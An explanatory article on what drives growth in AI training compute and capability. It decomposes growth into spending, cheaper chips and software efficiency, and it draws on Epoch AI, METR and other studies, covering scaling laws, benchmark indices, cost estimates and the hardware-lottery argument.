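# How cheaper compute, cloud access and investment affect the pace of AI progress

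## How money, chips and software turn into AI capability

Developers build an artificial intelligence (AI) system by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They run text, images or other data through the network in batches. After each batch, the training software calculates how far the network's output was from the right answer and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Weeks or months of training produce a model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

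Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, each called a FLOP. Compute means computing work or the capacity to do it, and training compute is the number of FLOP needed to produce one finished model. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Money, chips and software all affect how much training compute a model can get and how capable the resulting model is.

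### From dollars to effective compute

An accounting identity ties the money to the arithmetic:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar depends on the price-performance of chips (their peak computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price), how much of the time they are busy, and how close to their peak speed they run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, attributes the growth of training compute to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs, and more powerful and cost-effective chips. In the identity, more chips and longer runs count as dollars, while better chips count as FLOP per dollar.

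Software comes next. An improved algorithm, or better training data, lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing, and software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement halves, each FLOP does the work that two did before. Analysts record this as a doubling of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

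Analysts set software efficiency to 1 on a starting date of their choice. Effective compute is the number of FLOP developers would have needed to match a given model using the methods of that date. Because this quantity is hypothetical, nobody can observe it directly. Using a single multiplier for software efficiency also assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally, which is not always true.

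Because the terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. Suppose that in one year a developer quadruples its budget, the number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles, and better software halves the compute needed for a given result. Training compute grows by a factor of 4 × 2 = 8, and effective compute by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16. Adding the percentage increases would give 300% + 100% + 100% = 500%, well below the actual increase of 1,500%.

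Doublings, however, can be added together. The bigger budget contributed two doublings, cheaper computing one and better software one, for a total of four, or a factor of 16. Spending therefore supplied half of the growth in effective compute, and hardware and software a quarter each. A count of doublings is a logarithm to base 2. Researchers more often use base 10 and speak of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, but the shares are the same in any base.

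Shares of this kind divide up past growth, and they are a poor guide to what would have happened without one of the causes. If the developer in the example had kept its budget flat and nothing else had changed, it would still have had four times the effective compute. But cheaper chips may be why it raised its budget, and the extra compute may be how its researchers found the better software.

### What developers use compute for, and how they get it

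The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, researchers experiment with algorithms, data and settings, usually on smaller models, and abandon much of what they try. Research compute is the computing used for both the experiments and the final run. After release, each answer to a user takes more computing, called inference compute.

Many chips can do all of this work, so a company with a fixed stock of them can do more of one kind only by doing less of another. The uses also overlap, because running a model can be part of training it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017, used most of its training compute on simulated games that generated its training data, according to Epoch AI's review of compute trends up to May 2024. Developers now train language models partly in a similar way. The model produces many attempts at a problem,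 and software rewards the successful ones.

An estimate of a released model's training compute leaves out the compute used for the experiments that led to it and for serving its users. Two companies with equally large final training runs may differ greatly in how much they can experiment.

A developer can buy its compute, rent it, or receive it from an investor. Buying requires capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centres. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI and has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

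A developer that rents chips pays an hourly price for each one instead of buying them upfront. The provider can be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. In an investment deal, a cloud company takes a stake in the developer and provides computing credits, or money that the developer commits to spending on the cloud company's machines. All of these arrangements count as dollars in the identity above, but they differ in who bears the risk that chips will sit idle or become outdated.

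### From compute to capability

The last link in the chain is an empirical regularity, and nothing guarantees it in the way that arithmetic guarantees the identities. Researchers call it a scaling law. As effective compute grows, a model's error falls as a power of compute:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next fragment of text, and C is effective compute. E is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used, while A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a law of this general kind for language models in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022, mainly on how to split a given amount of compute between a larger model and more data.

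The exponent α is small. If it is 0.15, for example, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes roughly a hundred times the compute. The next halving takes another hundredfold increase. Steady improvement therefore requires inputs to keep multiplying, which is why discussions of AI progress focus on growth rates.

A model's error in predicting text does not directly measure what people usually mean by capability. The scaling law doesn't predict when a model will be able to fix a faulty program or check a proof. The link between error and capability is empirical, and on that evidence Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

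### Two yardsticks of capability

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that yield a score. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Once every good model scores close to 100%, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish between them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview of the index, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. Each model is assigned a number for its capability, and each benchmark is assigned one for its difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise with capability. An S-shaped curve converts these into a model's expected score on a benchmark, and the fitting procedure chooses the numbers that best fit all the known results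 at once. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks.

The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025 at 150. Only differences between scores carry meaning, along with changes in the pace at which the best score rises. The index has weaknesses that Epoch AI itself lists:

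- A highly specialised model can score low while being excellent at its speciality.
- Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively.
- Old scores shift slightly when new results come in and Epoch AI refits the whole index.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper also found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although the method uses no information about dates or compute. Training compute grew exponentially over the same years. This fits the general pattern of a scaling law, in which each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds a similar amount of capability. But software was also improving, and the index cannot separate its contribution from that of compute.

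METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human working time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

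GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it can work unattended, as people often assume. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

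The estimate of the long-run growth rate is much more reliable, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and an error of a factor of two barely changes it. According to the original paper, horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

It is harder to judge how well the measure applies to ordinary work. Most of METR's original tasks were self-contained software problems that a computer could grade. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. For one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot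 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is rapid improvement, but the success rate is still lower than a reader might expect, given that METR credited a 2025 model with a horizon of nearly five hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses similar company data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in real research. The tasks and grading differ too much for a direct comparison, but he is right to warn against treating a horizon as a description of the work AI can do in a real job, and METR gives the same warning.

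### The growth of training compute

Training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI. The total increase among the top five models is roughly 10,000-fold. A few entries from Epoch AI's database show how much training compute has grown, starting with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the early years of the current boom.

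| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

These growth rates are estimates and depend somewhat on which models and years are included. Epoch AI's regression on notable AI models of every kind since 2010 gives growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Language models started small and grew faster than that until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest other AI systems. From then until May 2024, the ten largest language models grew about 5 times a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Compounded over five years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 70.

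The compute estimate for GPT-4 supports the middle of the range. If compute had grown 4 times a year from GPT-3, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 5 times a year, it would have used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The GPT-4 estimate falls between these two figures.

Analysts broadly accept this record but disagree about what produced it and how much it improved AI capability. Some attribute it mainly to spending, since developers paid for far more chips and ran them for longer, and Epoch AI credits spending with most of the growth since 2010. Others think cheaper hardware mattered most, because today's budgets would have bought only a fraction of the compute at the chip prices of a decade ago. Others stress the cloud, which let companies rent the machines to train a large model without first raising the money for a data centre. Those who emphasise software argue that better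 algorithms and data have multiplied what each FLOP can achieve, perhaps by as much as compute itself has grown. Sceptics of scale point to the small exponent in the scaling law and expect each further multiplication of compute to bring fewer improvements that anyone will notice or pay for.

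## The view that spending drove the growth in compute

People who credit spending argue that AI models became more capable because developers trained them with more compute, and that compute grew mainly because developers paid for more chips and ran them for longer. They accept that chips improved, but they think a developer that bought the same number of chips every year and never trained for longer than a few days would have achieved only a small part of the growth in compute since 2012.

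OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) is an early statement of this view. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, or about tenfold a year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase, or about 15% of the doublings in that period. OpenAI attributed some of the growth to processors designed for neural networks, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

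Compute grew between two of OpenAI's examples, AlexNet and Google's 2016 Neural Architecture Search experiment, mostly because the later one used more chips. AlexNet's creators trained it on two Nvidia chips for five to six days. In Google's experiment, software designed neural networks and trained 12,800 of them to see which worked best. OpenAI estimated the compute at 800 chips running for 28 days, with each chip about 2.7 times as fast as AlexNet's. Compute therefore rose by a factor of about 400 × 5 × 2.7 = 5,400. The extra chips accounted for 70% of the doublings, the longer run for 19% and the faster chips for 11%. By 2024, Meta was training its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 chips, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*.

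*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), later made a similar argument, observing that new leading models more often came from larger networks and more powerful computers than from new concepts. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives a commercial version of the argument in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute.

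Carey (2018) replied to OpenAI that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. Growth did slow, from about tenfold a year to four- or fivefold in recent years. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* suggests that this happened because training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, though Epoch is not confident in that explanation. Epoch also found that AlphaGo Zero and a related system were outliers that exaggerated the earlier growth, so the slowdown was smaller than it looks.

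Spending still kept rising. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of buying the hardware for GPT-4 at about $800 million.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into growth in the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip. Its researchers estimated an average yearly growth factor for each quantity by fitting a trend to the logarithm of its values for the largest models. They then calculated each quantity's share of the growth by dividing the logarithm of its factor by the sum of the three logarithms. The share for the number of chips is ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.525 / 1.294 = 41%.

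| Component | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

More chips and longer runs together accounted for about 73% of the growth. Multiplying the three factors gives growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI found by measuring training compute directly. The gap arises because developers disclose different details about different models. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it had all three quantities, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct estimate.

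The shares depend only a little on which models and years Epoch AI includes. If it counts the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. If the analysis starts in 2017, speed per chip grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Epoch AI left out utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, because it had figures for only 22 models. In those models, utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year and would have accounted for 7% of the growth.

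Longer training runs probably cannot keep supplying a third of the growth in compute. A developer that waits before starting a run can use better chips and better algorithms, so if a run would take longer than a certain time, it is better to start later and train for less time. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects training runs for frontier language models to reach it around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If training time then stops growing, the number of chips would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year, instead of 1.69, to keep compute on its trend. Developers would have to buy or rent those chips, or take them from other work.

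### From numbers of chips to dollars

The 73% understates the contribution of spending, and the remaining 27% overstates that of cheaper computing, because newer chips are faster but also cost more. Cottier and colleagues list Nvidia's 2016 P100 at $5,699 and its 2020 A100 at $15,000. At the same numerical precision, the A100 was about 16 times as fast, or four doublings. Its price was 2.6 times as high, so a dollar bought only about six times as much speed. Roughly 1.4 of the four doublings came from paying more for each chip and should be counted as spending.

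A better method compares the growth of compute with the growth of its cost. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5, so each dollar bought 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as much compute each year. On a log scale, spending accounts for ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 78% of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing accounts for the other 22%. The spending share is slightly higher than the 73% from the physical decomposition, as expected, because this method counts the higher price of newer chips as spending.

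Other cost figures support the spending view less. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their estimate from cloud rental prices was 2.5, and their estimate excluding models trained on Google's own chips was 3.0. The table below divides the growth in compute using each of these cost figures, first with compute growing by a factor of 5 a year, as it has for language models since 2020, and then with the factor of 4.17 that Epoch AI measured from 2018.

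| Yearly growth in cost | Spending's share if compute grows 5× | Spending's share if compute grows 4.17× |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× (Epoch AI's dashboard) | 78% | 88% |
| 3.0× (Cottier and colleagues, without Google's chips) | 68% | 77% |
| 2.5× (Cottier and colleagues, cloud prices) | 57% | 64% |
| 2.4× (Cottier and colleagues, main estimate) | 54% | 61% |

No row's cost and compute figures cover exactly the same models and years. The 54% in the bottom row is the least reliable, because it combines costs from 2016 onwards with the faster growth in compute after 2020. It also implies that each year a dollar bought 2.1 times as much compute as the year before, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for chips alone are 1.35 to 1.49 times.

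Google's chips explain part of the difference. Google does not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues estimated that a chip from any generation between 2015 and 2021 cost the company roughly $5,000. Nvidia's prices rose steeply over those years. Including Google's models therefore lowers the measured growth in cost, but it is unclear how much of that reduction reflects Google's real costs rather than the estimate.

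Comparing the two ends of the series provides a further check. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. The compute of the largest known run rose about 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4. If these figures describe the same models, spending supplied about 73% of the growth. A range of 60% to 80% seems reasonable, and spending is the larger contributor even at the lower end.

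### What counts as the cost of a model

The figures above are amortised costs, which for hardware include only the value the chips lose during the training run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones appear. By their formula, a three-month run on a chip worth $10,000 costs about $800, plus energy. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million on this basis, one-twentieth of the purchase price of its hardware.

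Purchase cost better shows who could afford to train such a model, while amortised cost better shows what the training used up. The choice hardly affects the growth estimate, because purchase costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about as fast as amortised costs. Cost estimates for individual models are much rougher than the growth estimate. The hourly cost that Meta's engineers recorded for training the language model OPT-175B adds up to $1.98 million, while Cottier and colleagues estimated $0.7 million in amortised cost and $1.5 million at cloud prices.

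A more serious omission is the work done before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Including experiments raised their estimate of GPT-4's amortised hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. For the four models they studied closely, they estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost, including pay in company shares.

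OpenAI's experiments may have used an even larger share. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs and serving users. If experiments have grown faster than final runs, the figures above understate the growth in spending on each new model.

### How much of the improvement compute explains

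So far the evidence concerns the growth of compute. The spending view also needs compute to account for most of the improvement in AI models, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and fitted this regression:

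log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + date effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The date effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage in efficiency, the "secret sauce" of the title. The model effect is whatever remains.

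Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in the first part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own efficiency | +0.3 |
| Efficiency of the particular model | −1.3 |
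| Total | +2.5 |

(The entries do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

On these figures, compute could account for the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues also calculated compute's share of performance as 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier.

The share may well be lower, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute and the estimate in the data is 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times the largest run known to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than that run, compute would account for 2.2 of the 2.5 points, which is still most of the gain.

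The choice of starting model matters more. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the first part of the period, and it used about 27 times the training compute of Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues found a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute between their two models, whereas the increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about 24-fold. With the same coefficient, a 24-fold increase adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from progress shared by all developers. Compute would still contribute more than shared progress, but by a much smaller margin.

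The coefficient is also uncertain for frontier models. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the regression to the larger models of major developers, it fell from 0.79 to 0.47. That sample has only 61 models, and if compute was overestimated for the largest of them, the coefficient would be too low. Still, scale may have a smaller effect at the frontier than the average over all 809 models suggests.

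Compute matters much less below the frontier. Across the whole sample, it explained 32% of the variation in performance, and 47% remained unexplained by compute, date or developer. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency could be 41 times as efficient at turning compute into performance as one at the 10th. The compute required for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A company that wants to match an older model can therefore spend far less than the older model's developer did.

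Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used while answering (inference). When they added ten of these models as a check, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. Developers and users can also get better results by spending more on inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run. This supports a broader version of the spending view, in which money improves results both during and after training.

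### Whether money follows capability

Even a perfect correlation between compute and performance would not prove that spending caused the progress. Better researchers build better models, which attract customers and investors, whose money buys more compute. A company could therefore have the most compute and the best models because it started with the best researchers.

Friar's account of OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell whether compute drove revenue or revenue paid for compute. The company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue grew at nearly the same rate, from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Friar takes this as evidence that compute limits how many customers OpenAI can serve, and she believes that more compute would have brought faster growth. But revenue also pays for compute in the cycle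 she describes, so the figures would look the same if revenue from popular products had paid for the machines. OpenAI was also raising money for more compute at the time, which gave it a reason to favour Friar's interpretation. Timing doesn't show which caused the other either, because companies commit to compute years ahead based on the revenue they expect.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues removes part of this problem. It includes developer effects, so a company that is always better than its rivals cannot create a false link between compute and performance. The regression works less well when a company improves over time and raises more money as it does so. Developers also tend to test a method in small experiments before they spend heavily on it, so the largest runs may use the best methods. In both cases, the regression would attribute some of the gains from better research to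 compute.

Scaling-law experiments provide stronger evidence of causation. The same people train every model in a series with the same methods, so the developer's skill cannot explain why error falls as compute rises. The experiments show that more compute improves models, but they do not measure how much of the industry's progress came from compute.

Comparisons between rival companies are a weak test of the spending view, because under the scaling relationship a modest difference in compute should lower performance only slightly. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February 2026 that his company was spending "somewhat less" than some of its competitors, yet Anthropic's models have been among the strongest. With Mertens and colleagues' coefficient, a developer with half the compute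 of its rival would score about 44% on a test where the rival scored 50%. A moderately better method could make up for that difference. Making up for a hundredfold difference in compute would be much harder, and the compute of frontier models has grown by far more than that over the past decade.

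## The view that cheaper hardware made the growth possible

People who credit cheaper hardware accept that most of the growth in compute came from bigger budgets, but they argue that nobody would have approved those budgets if computing had not become so cheap. They also think that researchers had many of the winning methods decades ago, which began to work once laboratories could afford to run them at a useful scale.

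### Methods that had to wait for the machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) that cheaper hardware made AI's growth possible. He estimated that from the 1960s until 1990 a typical AI program ran at about one million instructions per second. Computers became far cheaper over those decades, but laboratories used the savings to replace shared mainframes with a small machine for each researcher. After 1990, the computing power available to a single program doubled about every year. Moravec observed that programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

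A simple version of the hardware view fits the decades before 1990 poorly. Hardware price-performance improved enormously, but AI programs gained little from it because nobody used the savings to run bigger computations.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century. He found exponential growth across five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He explained this growth as a feedback loop in which engineers use each generation of machines to design the next, and people invest more in improving computing as it becomes more useful.

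Rich Sutton, a pioneer of software that learns from rewards, applied the idea to research methods in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but those programs were later overtaken by general methods based on search and learning, which kept improving as computing power grew. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions.

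Sutton blamed the mistake on researchers' short time horizons. During a single project, computing power looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, the cost of computing falls so far that a different method can become the better choice. He concluded that researchers should prefer methods that keep improving with more computation, even if those methods do worse today. But his examples are all successes chosen in hindsight, and somebody still had to invent the general methods.

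### AlexNet and the hardware lottery

AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, is the best-known case of an old method that became affordable. Its basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s, as did the popular form of its training method. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

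The Toronto team trained AlexNet on two GTX 580s, graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sold to gamers for about $500 each. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits both drawing images and multiplying the large grids of numbers in a neural network. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network between the two cards.

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, AlexNet's training run, which took five to six days, would have taken almost six months on $1,000 of hardware in 2002. A small team that has to try many versions of a network cannot work at that pace.

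Gamers had paid for the development of the GPUs used to train AlexNet, so the chips' price owed almost nothing to interest in AI. This makes AlexNet good evidence that cheap hardware can cause AI progress. But the team also needed ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training photographs, and new techniques that stopped the network from simply memorising them. Nvidia had released general-purpose programming tools for its GPUs in 2007, five years before AlexNet.

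In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, drew a different conclusion from this history. She argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks were held back for decades because ordinary processors were poor at doing many calculations at once, and they succeeded after chips made for video games turned out to suit them. Hooker's example of an idea now at a disadvantage is the capsule network, an alternative design for image recognition whose operations run inefficiently on today's AI chips.

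If Hooker is right, cheaper hardware affected the direction of research as well as its speed, because researchers moved towards methods that relied on the kind of arithmetic whose price fell fastest. Her argument would also weaken Sutton's lesson, since a method may scale well only because engineers built chips for it. Her claim is hard to test because nobody has built equally good chips for the methods that lost out.

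### How fast chips have been getting cheaper

Epoch AI found that buyers of AI chips got about 49% more performance per dollar each year, after inflation, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money that buyers paid for them:

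performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip. A very efficient chip that few people bought barely affects the result. Epoch AI defines performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts a quarter as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Without this adjustment, chips would appear to improve whenever designers switched to shorter, less precise numbers.

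For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's data give these figures:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 15% |

The average rose mainly because buyers switched to newer chips. The H100 itself improved only from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years, as its price fell. Until mid-2024, when buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close relatives, average performance per dollar grew just 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Because the 49% figure averages these slow and fast periods, it is a poor forecast for any single year.

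Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer, because Epoch AI priced them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75% in the quarter ended July 2026. If the GB300 carried that margin, valuing it at production cost would raise its score from 2.33 to about 9, above Google's chip.

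Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to useful work, because memory, networking and software affect how much of that speed a developer can use. Peak speed can overstate or understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity at 8-bit precision had grown 2.6-fold.

### What a large training run would have cost on older chips

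Epoch AI compared two Nvidia chips, the GB300 and the P100 from 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is an increase of about 49% a year over nine years.

A training run that costs $500 million on GB300s would cost more than $18 billion at the P100's price-performance. These figures cover only the use of the chips during the run, and buying the chips would cost much more. GPT-4's hardware cost about 20 times as much to buy as the amortised cost of using it for training. At that ratio, the hardware for this run would cost about $10 billion with GB300s and about $370 billion with P100s.

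The factor of 200 is based on the GB300's speed with 4-bit numbers, which are harder to use in training than in serving users. With 16-bit numbers, the GB300 is only about 130 times as fast as the P100, according to Nvidia's specifications. At that ratio, the run would cost about $12 billion on the older chips.

According to Nvidia figures reproduced by the investment firm BOND, a $1 billion data centre could deliver 225 times as many operations per second in 2024 as in 2016. The 2024 figure works out at 20 quadrillion operations per second for each chip, which matches Nvidia's headline speed for 4-bit numbers. Adjusting for precision reduces the gain to about 56-fold. The headline speed also relies on the chip skipping half of the numbers because they are zero, and without that the gain falls to about 28-fold. These two results provide a rough check on Epoch AI's factor of 37, which lies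 between them.

The same figures show that newer chips use much less electricity for the same work. Nvidia puts the data centre's power use at 37 megawatts in 2016 and 21 in 2024. Matching the 2024 data centre with 2016 chips would have taken one to two gigawatts, or 28 to 56 times the 2016 figure. Even a developer with unlimited money would have struggled to find that much power.

Probably no one would have paid $18 billion for the run, a sum close to OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025. A developer might have raised the money by 2025 on the strength of its existing products, but it would first have needed the earlier models that made those products possible.

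GPT-4 is therefore a better test. On Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's A100, the chip of that period, gave about ten times as much performance per dollar as the P100. Cottier and colleagues' list prices imply a smaller, sixfold gain. Without a tenfold gain, GPT-4's hardware would have cost about $8 billion instead of $800 million. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have trained a smaller model or waited.

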